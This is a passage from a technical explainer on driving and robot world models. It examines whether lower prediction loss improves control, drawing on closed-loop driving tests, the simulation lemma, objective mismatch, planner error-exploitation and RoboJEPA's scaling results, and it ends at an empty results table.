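4 × max(0, 1 − vᵢ/vᵣ) otherwise

where vᵢ is the impact speed and vᵣ a reference speed, so braking before a crash earns partial credit. The next table gives open-loop errors on two public datasets beside closed-loop results for head-on encounters.

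| Parameters | Driving demonstrations | minADE, nuScenes (m) | minADE, nuPlan (m) | Collisions | Mean deviation from guiding path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 206 million | About a quarter | 1.14 | 0.76 | 44.4% | 2.62 |
| 206 million | All | 1.00 | 0.68 | 50.0% | 2.02 |
| 356 million | All | 0.85 | 0.53 | 70.0% | 1.23 |
| 1.35 billion | All | 0.80 | 0.52 | 56.8% | 1.54 |

The policy with the worst open-loop errors had the fewest collisions. Bartoccioni and colleagues suggest that larger, longer-trained policies stick more rigidly to the expected path, which is dangerous when another car is approaching on it. The trend is uneven, since the largest model crashed less than the middle one. The score is also easy to exploit. A faulty model earned more than 4 out of 5 by leaving the road, which avoided the staged encounters.

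Differences between the tests help reconcile these findings. In both studies, scaling up generally brought the policy closer to human driving. Waymo's test largely rewards that closeness, while NeuroNCAP creates emergencies in which following the expected path causes a crash. The studies also differ in data and inputs. VaVAM learned to drive from about 100 hours of demonstrations, using a single front camera.

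### Rare events and average loss

Emergencies have little effect on an open-loop average because they are rare. Suppose a test contains 100,000 scenes, and a crash is possible in only one of them, where another car runs a red light. Policy A brakes for the other car and has an error of 1.00 metre in every scene. Policy B has an error of 0.95 metres in the ordinary scenes, but in the emergency it fails to brake and crashes, with an error of 30 metres. B's average displacement error (ADE) over the whole test is 0.9503 metres, which is still lower than A's.

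During training, too, a small improvement in predictions on thousands of empty roads can reduce the loss more than learning to handle the red light.

Changing the mix of training examples helps to some extent. Hu and colleagues sampled GAIA-1's footage so that rare locations, weather, steering and speeds appeared more often. They used the square root of full balancing to improve balance without discarding too much data. If footage were split into 1% with snow and 99% without, this rule would raise snow's share to about 9%. Resampling can only raise the share of events that the cars have recorded and someone has labelled, and a near miss may not stand out by its steering or speed.

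The other remedy is to test on difficult scenes. Baniodeh and colleagues selected interesting and varied scenarios for their closed-loop tests instead of sampling ordinary driving. A team with a video model could report the model's loss separately for braking, merging and pedestrians crossing, so that a gain on empty roads does not hide a failure elsewhere.

### Adding image prediction to a driving policy

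*World Models* treats it as an open question whether photorealistic driving video improves planning or mainly supplies extra training data. Image prediction may also help by giving a policy more to learn from. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveVLA-W0*, tested this with policies that take front-camera images, instructions and past actions and output a path. They trained each policy once on actions alone and once with an added image-prediction loss:

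L = L_action + α · L_image

where α sets the weight of the image loss. The second version is a world-action model, though it skips generating images when it drives. The group ran the comparison with two kinds of network, one that represents images as discrete tokens and another that uses continuous features, on training sets of 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million frames.

| Network | Training frames | ADE, actions only (m) | ADE with image prediction (m) | Change in ADE | Change in collision rate |
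|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete tokens, 8 billion parameters | 70,000 | 2.85 | 2.75 | −3.6% | −2.7% |
| | 700,000 | 1.54 | 1.60 | +3.6% | −8.0% |
| | 70 million | 1.48 | 1.06 | −28.8% | −19.7% |
| Continuous features, 7 billion parameters | 70,000 | 3.15 | 2.53 | −19.9% | −12.2% |
| | 700,000 | 1.42 | 1.34 | −5.4% | +11.0% |
| | 70 million | 1.11 | 1.06 | −3.7% | −15.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that world modelling "amplifies the data scaling law". Their results for the discrete-token network support this. As training data grew from 700,000 to 70 million frames, the network's average displacement error fell by only 4% with action training alone, but by 34% with image prediction added. The continuous-feature network's error fell by 22% and 21% respectively, so image prediction lowered the error without increasing the benefit of extra data. Image prediction also improved that network's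 collision rate at the largest data scale but worsened it at the middle one.

All these results come from 100 difficult test scenarios and have no error ranges. If the group used its published training settings at every scale, pre-training made about one pass through the largest dataset and over a thousand through the smallest. In that case, the differences in results may partly reflect how well image prediction limits overfitting.

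A second experiment tested transfer between datasets. The group trained the discrete-token policy on nuPlan and then on NAVSIM, a smaller benchmark with more difficult manoeuvres. NAVSIM scores each planned path as

NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

The terms measure avoiding at-fault collisions (NC), staying on the drivable area (DAC), progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). The first two terms multiply the rest, so a path that scores zero on either scores zero overall. Without the first stage, the policy scored 80.7 out of 100. Pre-training on image prediction alone raised this to 84.1, and including the car's actions raised it to 85.6. The last gain may come from better predictions of what actions do, or simply from learning to choose actions, since that version also trained on the action loss.

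In NAVSIM, the policy fixes its path after the first camera images and receives no new ones as the simulated car moves. The in-house collision rate is measured the same way, so neither measurement is fully closed-loop. Image prediction clearly helped some of these policies plan a few seconds ahead, but the experiments don't show whether it would help them recover from their own mistakes.

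## What a lower prediction loss guarantees a controller

In games, driving and robotics, prediction loss has fallen smoothly as developers used more compute. A team paying for the next tenfold increase would like a guarantee that control will improve too. Reinforcement learning has a theorem that gives roughly this guarantee, the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It bounds the error in a world model's estimate of a policy's results, based on the model's error on single steps. The bound is so loose that a video model would need an almost perfect loss for the guarantee to be useful over a long task.

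### The simulation lemma in steps

Suppose a robot earns a reward between 0 and R_max at every step, for example 1 for each step in which it keeps hold of a cup. The value V(s) of its policy is the total reward it can expect from state s onwards, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. With γ slightly below 1, every value lies between 0 and R_max/(1−γ). V̂(s) is the value the same policy would have if the world model's predictions were true. For simplicity, assume that the model predicts rewards correctly and errs only about the next state.

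The lemma measures this error by total variation, the largest difference between the model's probability for any event and the true one. Let ε be an upper limit on this error for every state and action. If ε = 0.001 and the cup slips 2% of the time, the model's predicted probability of a slip must be between 1.9% and 2.1%.

A policy's value equals its next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

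V(s) = r(s) + γ E_P[V(s′)]
V̂(s) = r(s) + γ E_P̂[V̂(s′)]

Here E_P averages over the real next states s′, and E_P̂ over the predicted ones. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the reward. Adding and subtracting γ E_P̂[V(s′)] then splits the difference into two parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ (E_P[V(s′)] − E_P̂[V(s′)]) + γ E_P̂[V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first part is the effect of one wrong prediction. At most a share ε of the probability is in the wrong place, and moving it changes the average by no more than ε times the full range of values. This part is therefore at most γεR_max/(1−γ). The second part carries over the errors from later steps. If Δ is the largest gap between V and V̂ at any state, this part is at most γΔ. Together they give

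Δ ≤ γεR_max/(1−γ) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives the simulation lemma:

Δ ≤ γεR_max/(1−γ)²

If γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.001, values range from 0 to 100 and the bound on the value error is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. So even if a model never misplaces more than a thousandth of the probability, its estimate of a policy's value can be off by almost a tenth of the range.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this derivation lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead track the share on which model and reality still agree, which after t steps is at least (1−ε)ᵗ. With correct rewards, this gives

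Δ ≤ R_max/(1−γ) − R_max/(1−γ(1−ε))

or 9.0 in the example. Nobody can improve on this bound, because a simple case reaches it. Suppose the robot never drops the cup, so its policy is worth 100, but the model predicts a 0.1% chance at each step of dropping it for good. The model then puts the value at 91.

Both bounds apply to a single fixed policy. Lobel and Parr show that when a planner or learning algorithm uses the model to choose a policy, the chosen policy can fall short of the best one by up to twice the corresponding bound. This is because the model's value estimates can be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one.

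### From loss to the bound

For a model trained with cross-entropy, the expected loss on a step has two parts:

expected loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ P̂)

H(P), the entropy of the real next frame, is the true irreducible loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the excess that comes from the model's errors. Pinsker's inequality converts this excess, measured in nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones), into a limit on total variation:

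ε ≤ √(KL/2)

An excess of 0.01 nats per step gives ε ≤ 0.071. With the same γ, the simulation lemma then bounds the error at 700, which is vacuous because no two values can differ by more than 100. The lemma's bound becomes vacuous at an excess of just 0.0002 nats. Lobel and Parr's bound always stays below 100, but at 0.01 nats it is still 87.5.

Each step here is a whole frame, so the excess loss adds up over the frame's tokens. With 540 tokens per frame, an excess of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5.4 nats per frame, and Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound of 1.6 on ε. Since ε is a total variation distance, which cannot exceed 1 anyway, this bound guarantees nothing about the controller.

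The guarantee improves slowly with compute because the limit on ε scales with the square root of the excess. Cutting the limit tenfold requires cutting the excess a hundredfold, which takes 10²⁰ times the compute if the excess falls as C^−0.1. The excess is also uncertain, because a team can estimate the entropy only from the fitted irreducible loss E, which is an extrapolation.

An empty bound doesn't show that control will fail, because the lemma describes the worst case. That case occurs only if the model's errors move probability between the best and worst outcomes at every step and never cancel out. Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a model predicts a single future in which the cup is a millimetre from its true position, its total variation is 1, the maximum, yet the gripper would probably still close around the cup. For the same reason, the lemma guarantees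 nothing about models that predict one set of features, such as RoboJEPA, although planners have used them successfully.

The error bound is also smaller for short plans. With ε = 0.071 and a reward of up to 1 after each of five steps, Lobel and Parr's overlap argument limits the error to 0.97 out of 5. A robot that observes its surroundings again after each action needs only short predictions like these, but this bound doesn't cover what happens after the fifth step.

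### Recorded actions and chosen actions

The lemma derived above requires a small error for every action in every state. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that requires only a small average error, but this error is averaged over the states and actions that the policy reaches inside the model, whereas training loss is averaged over the recordings.

The two averages can differ greatly. If the policy reaches no situation more than 100 times as often as the recordings do, an average excess of 0.01 nats on the recordings could be as high as 1 nat for the policy. For actions that the recordings lack, the excess has no upper limit. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* gives the extreme case of a model with zero error on recorded data and an arbitrarily large error elsewhere. For example, a model trained only on gentle pushes may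 predict them perfectly but fail to predict that a hard push tips the cup over.

The same work includes a small experiment with world models that predict features. On PushT, three networks trained in the same way from different random starts had validation losses within about 8% of one another, but planners using them succeeded in 78%, 84% and 92% of attempts. Across all runs on two tasks, the rank correlation with success was 0.024 for validation loss and 0.62 for a measure of rollout accuracy on the states the planner reached. Neither figure is precise, because each training method had only three random starts. Choosing models by the rollout measure didn't beat choosing them by success.

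Training on the planner's own proposals addresses the problem directly. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) repeatedly corrects the trajectories that a planner produces and adds them to the training data.

### Errors that compound

Errors accumulate in a rollout even when every action resembles the recordings. By Lobel and Parr's overlap argument, a model with ε = 0.001 still agrees with reality on at least 90% of the probability after 100 steps. With ε = 0.071, the guaranteed agreement falls to 48% after ten steps and 3% after fifty.

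Validation loss usually measures one-step error, so it can miss this accumulation. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three checkpoints of LeWorldModel, a feature-predicting world model, on a task of navigating between two rooms. Their one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. Checkpoints with lower error planned better when the goal was near, but when it was farther away, the two most accurate checkpoints did worse than random actions. The checkpoints also differed in how many past frames they received, and three checkpoints are too few to separate the effect of that difference from the effect of accuracy.

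### Small objects

If a new model's error at the contact between gripper and cup, which covers 0.13% of the image, rises to five times its old level, the average error rises by about half a percent. A 1% improvement in the rest of the image is then enough to lower the average error, even though the model predicts the contact much less accurately.

*Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation* (2024) tested how this weighting affects control. It used Dreamer, a reinforcement learning agent that trains inside its own world model, on tasks where the agent had to reach a marked target or move an object to it. Giving the target a much larger weight in the world model's loss improved the model's reconstruction of the target and let the agent learn the task. The best weight varied with the environment.

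*TaskSense* (2026) instead uses an attention mechanism to filter out task-irrelevant parts of the image before the world model encodes it. But *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) cites the game model DIAMOND as a case where visual details mattered for control. It also cites several studies in which good-looking predictions did not lead to task success.

### Planners that seek out errors

A planner makes the effect of model errors worse because it selects for them. Let D(u) be the true final distance from the goal after plan u, and D̂(u) the distance that the model predicts. The planner picks the plan û with the lowest D̂, while u* is the plan that would really end closest. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* proves that

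D(û) − D(u*) ≤ 2 max |D̂(u) − D(u)|

where the maximum runs over every plan the planner considers. An average error can be tiny while this maximum is huge. Errors in one direction do most of the damage. If the model wrongly makes a bad plan look worse, the planner avoids it anyway. If the model makes it look excellent, the planner chooses it.

A longer search gives the planner more chances to find such a plan. If a planner examines 9,000 candidates and the errors in predicted distance are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one centimetre, the largest error in a plan's favour will typically be nearly four centimetres.

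Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed the effect in published world models. They ran the same kind of search as RoboJEPA's, with 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, and executed the current plan in the simulator after every round. In a task called Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predicted cost for the plan kept falling. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, they failed on at most 8%.

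The bad plans were hard to detect from the model's predictions because the predicted states looked realistic. Limiting actions to the recorded range helped on Wall but not in a task of moving a cube with a robot arm, where the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Tian and colleagues had more success using an inverse dynamics model to infer actions from the predicted states, then penalising plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. Success on Wall rose from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model, so its prediction loss didn't change.

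### Objective mismatch

The standard procedure in model-based reinforcement learning solves two optimisation problems in turn. Training looks for the model parameters that make the recorded transitions most likely, and control then looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Reward plays no part in training. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and tested how much it matters on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure run.

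They trained 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, and compared each model's likelihood on held-out data with the reward that a planner earned using it. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward when the data were recordings of expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend when the data covered the full range of states and actions. This fits the idea that accuracy matters mainly in the situations a good controller visits.

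They also attacked a cart model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180, by searching for changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Changing this layer, which holds only about 1% of the parameters, reduced the reward to 98 and slightly improved the likelihood. The attack shows that a model with a good loss can still produce poor control. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, which doesn't search for bad controllers.

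Lambert and colleagues improved control when data were scarce by giving more weight to transitions near the best trajectory, but this requires knowing that trajectory in advance. Likelihood correlated somewhat better with reward when they measured it on whole trajectories instead of shuffled single steps, and any team can measure it that way. Their models were small networks that received positions and speeds directly, so the effects may differ in size in large video models. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many remedies that followed.

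### Value equivalence

One remedy changes what counts as a correct model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that a planner performs with a policy π and an estimate v of how good each state is:

T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if this calculation gives the same result with both models for every policy and function in those sets. A model can get the view through the window completely wrong and still be value equivalent to the real environment if none of the functions depends on the view.

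This leaves a model much freedom. A complete description of a world with 100 states and 4 actions needs 39,600 independent transition probabilities. Grimm and colleagues prove a formula showing that matching the truth for all policies and ten functions can leave as many as 36,000 dimensions unconstrained. Each added function removes some of that freedom, and with 100 independent functions only the perfect model remains.

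A limited network may therefore do better by ignoring part of the world. Grimm and colleagues prove that training for maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one. They also compared the two kinds of training on simple navigation, catching and balancing tasks, using models with restricted capacity. Training for value equivalence generally led to better policies, and its advantage was largest when capacity was most restricted. They interpret DeepMind's successful game-playing system MuZero as an application of the same idea.

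Value equivalence is hard to apply to a general world model because someone has to choose the policies and functions. A developer training on a million hours of video doesn't know which tasks will come later and has no rewards for most of the footage. Covering more tasks also brings the requirement closer to predicting everything. Value equivalence thus explains why good control on a known task doesn't require lower loss, but it doesn't provide a ready replacement for the loss in large-scale pre-training.

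In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested how irrelevant prediction errors affect control in a small grid world where an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. Six of the 12 numbers that describe the world matter for this task, and the other six describe distractions. They added noise to either half of a perfect model's predictions. Two of the resulting models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but one succeeded in 97% of attempts and the other in 37%. When a new task used one of the distracting numbers to mark the correct goal, the ranking of models with equal total error reversed. The planner was designed to read only the relevant numbers, so errors in the others were certain to be harmless. The useful findings are how much the success rates differed and that the difference depended on the task.

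### The case for loss as a proxy

Loss is convenient to measure, but Pearce and colleagues also give another reason to use it. They suggest that as a model's loss gradually falls, the model learns first shapes and colours, then textures and physics, then rare interactions between objects, and finally other players' behaviour. If so, a model whose loss is already low can improve further only by learning the things needed for control. The argument is plausible, but it also implies that we can learn little about control from the first large falls in loss.

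Pearce and colleagues found correlations stronger than −0.94 between loss and reward in behaviour cloning, based on a 2023 study in which Tuyls and colleagues trained small networks to imitate skilled artificial players of Atari games and NetHack. These games take little compute to run, so Tuyls and colleagues could measure the reward of many checkpoints. A cloned policy chooses actions directly, without a planner that could exploit errors in its predictions.

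Pearce and colleagues used recorded actions to generate 1,024 ten-second videos from each of several world-model checkpoints, then compared them with the real recordings. Loss had a correlation of 0.83 with FVD and 0.77 with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. Two early checkpoints of the largest model were the only clear exceptions. This is good evidence that lower loss improves rollouts that use recorded actions. The test didn't cover actions that a planner would choose, and Pearce and colleagues list downstream performance as an open question.

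Pooling models of very different scale can by itself produce a high correlation between prediction loss and control success, since more training usually improves both. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) checked for this with four behaviour-cloning policies on a real, low-cost robot arm. Increasing the training episodes from 12 to 200 lowered held-out action error and raised success for every policy. But among checkpoints trained on the same episodes, error and success were unrelated, so the number of episodes would have predicted success just as well as the error did.

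The same caution applies to the correlations that Pearce and colleagues found. A strong correlation across scales gives reason to expect that the next, much larger model will be better, but much less reason to prefer one of two similar checkpoints because its loss is slightly lower.

### When two losses are comparable

A difference in loss between models A and B has two sources:

loss_A − loss_B = (floor_A − floor_B) + (excess_A − excess_B)

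The floor is the lowest loss any model could reach on a given target and test set. When two models predict the same target on the same test set, they have the same floor, so the difference between their losses reflects their errors. If the target or test set differs, part of that difference comes from how predictable the data are, and the losses are not comparable. Predicting half a second ahead instead of a tenth changes the floor, as does changing the tokeniser.

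The *VidaForge* experiment on coverage and quality shows how easily this goes wrong. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions cut 200,000 videos into 716,000 clips. They then used a filter based on exposure, motion, appearance, on-screen text and duplication to select or reject each clip. They built four training sets from the selected and rejected clips, and trained the video generator Wan 2.1 and the feature predictor V-JEPA 2 three times on each set. All runs for a given model processed the same number of clips.

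| Training set | Distinct clips and passes | Wan: video benchmark score | V-JEPA 2: action recognition | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 580,000, once | 60.64 | 16.26% | Neither model |
| Selected | 290,000, twice | 59.74 | 15.71% | Wan, validation |
| Random half of mixed | 290,000, twice | 59.48 | 15.31% | Neither model |
| Rejected | 290,000, twice | 59.42 | 15.10% | Wan, training; V-JEPA 2, training and validation |

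Both models had their lowest training loss on the rejected clips, although those clips gave the lowest average scores in the table. Each training loss came from a different set of clips, and the rejected clips showed less motion on average, which probably made them easier to predict.

*VidaForge* removed that difference by using three shared validation sets, but training on the rejected clips still gave the lowest loss on all three. Shared validation sets aren't enough to make V-JEPA 2's losses comparable between runs, because its encoder trains together with its predictor and every run ends up with a different target. During training, the loss even rose while action recognition improved.

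Wan's validation losses meet both conditions, since every run predicted the same fixed latents on the same clips. Even so, training on the selected clips gave the lowest loss on all three validation sets, while training on the mixed set gave a higher score on the video benchmark in each of the three runs, by 0.53 to 1.15 points. The benchmark scores complete videos generated from its own prompts, while the validation loss measures how well the network removes noise from existing clips. Wan's videos were often still incoherent after such short runs.

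## Testing transfer by planning with the model

The simulation lemma guarantees so little for a video model that teams have to test whether better prediction improves control. Planning makes the test fairly simple. A team trains world models of several sizes, runs the same search procedure with each one on the same tasks, and compares how often the robot succeeds. The search needs no trained policy, so only the world model changes.

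Meta's RoboJEPA, which came out in October 2026, is an experiment of this kind. Zholus and colleagues trained predictors of eight sizes and ran over 50,000 planning attempts in simulation and on a real robot arm. Prediction and planning both improved with scale, though the evidence is much stronger for prediction and simple movements than for handling objects. In January 2026, Garrido and colleagues, also at Meta, had found that more training data improved prediction but brought no clear improvement in planning, a result that conflicts with RoboJEPA's less than it seems to.

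### The cross-entropy method

The planner has to find actions that the world model predicts will make the scene look like a goal photograph. On the real arm, each RoboJEPA plan covers five steps, each with three numbers for the gripper's movement and one for opening or closing it. Trying just ten values for each of these 20 numbers would mean testing 10²⁰ plans. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in 1997, is a search method rather than a training loss. It needs to test far fewer plans because it improves random guesses over several rounds.

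1. The planner sets a mean and a spread for each of the 20 numbers.
2. It draws 4,096 action sequences at random around the means.
3. The world model rolls out each sequence from the latest camera views, while the robot stands still.
4. The planner measures how far the last predicted frame of each rollout is from the goal photograph, in features, and keeps the 20 closest sequences.
5. It shifts the means and spreads towards those of the 20 best sequences and returns to step 2.

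For the gripper's movement, the shift in step 5 is

μ ← 0.85 μ_best + 0.15 μ
σ ← 0.30 σ_best + 0.70 σ

where μ is the mean, σ is the spread, and the subscript marks the values for the 20 best sequences. Suppose the gripper has to move 10 cm to the right and the search starts with μ = 0 and σ = 15 cm. If the 20 best guesses average 8 cm with a spread of 3 cm, the next round samples around 6.8 cm with a spread of 11.4 cm. Keeping most of the old spread stops a few lucky guesses from ending the search too early. The plainer version in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* lacks this brake and adopts the mean and spread of the best sequences outright after each round.

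The first plan takes 15 rounds. After every two actions by the arm, the cameras take new pictures and the planner runs ten more rounds, starting from the unused part of the old plan. Over an attempt of 20 actions, the world model rolls out about 430,000 sequences.

*Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that this kind of search ranks candidates only by their distance in features. A prediction error that adds the same amount to every candidate's distance therefore does not change the ranking. Small objects have little influence on either this distance or the training loss. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a similar planner in which every patch of the image contributes to a single cost. RoboJEPA's planner compares 300 patches per camera view with the goal, so a cup that covers six of them makes up 2% of the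 view.

### How the RoboJEPA models work

A frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, converts each patch of a camera frame into 1,664 numbers. The predictor is a transformer that takes these features, along with the robot's position and actions, from at most eight time steps and makes a single prediction of the next frame's features. Only the predictor changes size, from 7 layers and 22 million parameters to 72 layers and 8 billion, so the results concern how well a network learns motion from fixed features.

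The training data come from 23 public datasets and 12 embodiments. A single two-armed robot from the AgiBot World collection supplies over half of the mixture. Because the robots use different commands, the predictor has a separate input layer for each of 26 combinations of robot and action format. DROID alone appears in six formats, including gripper positions and joint velocities. The group found early on that describing the same movement in several ways improved the model without extra compute.

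Half of the training loss measures one-step predictions from real frames. The other half measures rollouts:

L = ½ L_one-step + ½ L_rollout

The learning rate stays constant for most of the run and falls to zero over the last 5,000 steps. The group could therefore run the constant phase once per model size and run the final decay from several points along it, which produced models with many compute budgets between 2 × 10¹⁹ and 9.5 × 10²² operations.

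The operation counts seem to leave out the encoder. A training step for the smallest predictor is counted as 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, but running the two-billion-parameter encoder on the same frames would take roughly nine times as many. A team planning a small model would need to add the encoder's operations to its compute estimate.

Zholus and colleagues never varied the size of their dataset. Their largest model trained for 300,000 steps, with 512 clips of 16 frames in each step. At five frames per second, that is about 137,000 hours of robot activity, or about 20 passes through the 6,692-hour dataset. One appendix describes the runs as single-epoch, meaning one pass through the data, but the conclusion mentions several passes, which fits the arithmetic. The scaling law therefore describes the effect of more compute on a fixed dataset, and it gives no estimate of what ten times the footage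 would add.

### A scaling law with a changing exponent

The group measured prediction by giving each model a starting frame and the recorded actions, then averaging its feature error L over a nine-step rollout. The test recordings show real DROID scenes and simulated RoboCasa kitchens that were not in the training data. The training data did include the same robots, so the tests measure transfer to new scenes but not to new robots.

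The compute-optimal frontier followed

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

In an ordinary power law, γ is zero and every tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the error above E. With a positive γ, the share grows. The DROID fit has E = 0.218, A = 7.96 × 10⁻¹⁹, α = 1.91 and γ = 0.02308. Going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations removes 46% of the error above E, and the next two tenfold increases remove 58% and 67% of what remains above it. The ordinary power law for the same runs has a lower floor, E = 0.182, and each tenfold increase removes 29% of the error above that floor. The table shows the errors predicted by the two published fits.

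| Compute (operations) | Law with changing exponent | Ordinary power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.288 | 0.286 |
| 10²¹ | 0.256 | 0.255 |
| 10²² | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| 10²³ | 0.223 | 0.219 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.219 | 0.208 |

The curves separate only at the largest budgets, where the group tested them. It fitted four formulas to the errors of the models with up to 2 billion parameters, then compared the formulas' predictions with the measured errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The law with the changing exponent missed by an average of 0.0006 on DROID and 0.0014 on RoboCasa, while the ordinary power law missed by 0.0020 and 0.0037. A miss of 0.0006 is small compared with the drop in error of about 0.011 that the law predicts between 10²² and 10²³ operations.

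This is good evidence that prediction error is predictable, although the test was a little easier than it sounds. The group chose this formula because it did best on the two largest sizes, so those models were not fully held out. The extrapolation may also have been short. If the 2-billion-parameter model trained for as many steps as the largest one, the fit already reached 2.4 × 10²² operations, a quarter of the largest compute budget.

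A team reusing the published formula should be careful. With the DROID values, the curve changes direction where ln C = α/2γ, at about 10¹⁸ operations. Below that point, the formula implies that more compute makes predictions worse. No RoboJEPA run was that small, but the formula can't be used to plan a pilot that small. Within the tested range, rounding also limits the formula's accuracy. The published α of 1.91 could stand for anything from 1.905 to 1.915, and the formula multiplies it by ln C, which is about 51 at 10²² operations. Rounding α can therefore shift the predicted error by about 0.004, over six times the average miss on the held-out models. Meta has released the checkpoints, so a team can measure the checkpoints' errors and refit the curve.

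The "irreducible" level E is the least certain value. The four formulas, fitted to the same DROID results, give values from 0.098 to 0.218. The most accurate formula predicts that ten times the largest budget would lower the error by only about 0.004, while the ordinary power law predicts 0.011. Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to saturation and will need more, and more varied, recordings to improve much. That is plausible after 20 passes through the same data, but they did not test it. E also fell on both test sets when they changed only the last phase of training and kept the same recordings, so some of the supposedly irreducible error was due to the first training recipe.

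### Compute thresholds for four skills

Zholus and colleagues built four control tasks in RoboCasa, again in kitchens that the models had not trained on. The reward is the progress towards the goal,

r = max(0, 1 − d/d₀)

where d is the remaining distance and d₀ the distance at the start. The planner draws 1,024 sequences per round and plans again after every action.

| Task | Steps in each plan | Rollouts in the last training phase | Compute at which the skill appeared |
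|---|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 1 | 2 steps | About 10²⁰ |
| Do the same while holding an object | 1 | 2 steps | About 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Reach a position behind an obstacle | 5 | 10 steps | From 10²¹, levelling off near 10²² |
| Push an object towards a target | 5 | 10 steps | About 10²² |

The first two tasks need only one-step plans because moving straight towards the goal always helps. Compute-optimal models with 50 to 100 million parameters could already do both, and performance soon levelled off.

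Pushing is harder partly because of how the planner scores plans. The arm has to come down, push a bag of flour and rise again, and the goal photograph shows the arm back where it started. While the arm is pushing, its position doesn't match the photograph, and only the few patches that show the bag are closer to the goal. The planner will choose to push only if the model predicts the bag's small movement well enough to outweigh the arm's mismatch.

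No model trained with less than about 10²² operations succeeded at pushing. Success here means only that the bag moved towards its target, so the threshold marks when the planner starts pushing in the right direction, not when it can deliver an object to a chosen spot. Zholus and colleagues conclude that the skill depends on compute regardless of model size. But the models they report as succeeding had 2, 4 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a much smaller model could do it with the same compute.

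The summary curves for these tasks make progress look steadier than a single training run would. The group sorted the checkpoints by compute and dropped those that scored too far below a running average, but kept all the unusually good ones. The cut-off was half a standard deviation for the two easy tasks and two standard deviations for the obstacle task, and the group dropped nothing for pushing. This is a reasonable way to estimate the best achievable result, but a team that trains one model may get a result this filter would have dropped.

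A different encoder, dataset or planner could shift all four thresholds, so Zholus and colleagues recommend that a team first build tests for the skills it needs, then estimate the minimum compute required for those skills.

### Why obstacle avoidance needed longer training rollouts

In the obstacle task, a coffee machine stands between the gripper and its goal. A planner that looks only one step ahead gets stuck at the machine, because every path around it starts with a move that brings the gripper little or no closer to the goal. The planner used for this task therefore looks five steps ahead and scores only the fifth predicted frame, which builds on the model's previous four predictions.

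In the first training recipe, the models learned from rollouts of only two steps. A larger model could get better at those two steps without getting better at the third, fourth and fifth, which would explain why reward on the obstacle task was only weakly related to compute. Nine-step prediction error already fell smoothly under this recipe, so a team that tracked only the error would have expected steady progress on the obstacle task too.

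The group then returned to the checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase and repeated the last 5,000 training steps with ten-step rollouts. The models learned to predict the correct features from their own slightly wrong predictions, in rollouts twice as long as the planner needs. After this change, reward rose clearly with compute. Models below 300 million parameters still stopped at a reward of about 0.3, which corresponds to a gripper stuck on the wrong side of the machine.

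For the largest model, each new step takes over three times as much compute as an old one, but all 5,000 together take only about 5% as much as its main training phase. For the smallest model, they take more compute than the smallest training run in the study. This probably helps explain why the new recipe gave lower prediction error only above a certain amount of compute, given as about 10²¹ operations in the main text and 5 × 10²⁰ in an appendix.

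The group also added training images with twice the width and height at the same time, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of longer rollouts. The longer rollouts are still the more likely cause, because the planner kept using the smaller images.

### Results on a real arm

For the hardware tests, Zholus and colleagues used a Franka arm with one camera beside it and one on its wrist. To make the goal photograph, they ran the arm through a fixed motion and placed the object at the gripper by hand. The planner could move, open and close the gripper but not rotate it. Grasping only requires the arm to grip the object. Lifting requires the arm to hold the object in the air until the end of the attempt, and pick and place requires the object to end up at the target, even if the arm drops it repeatedly on the way.

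The table gives success rates, followed in brackets by average progress, which includes partial credit for unfinished attempts. For each size, the group used the checkpoint with the most training compute.

| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
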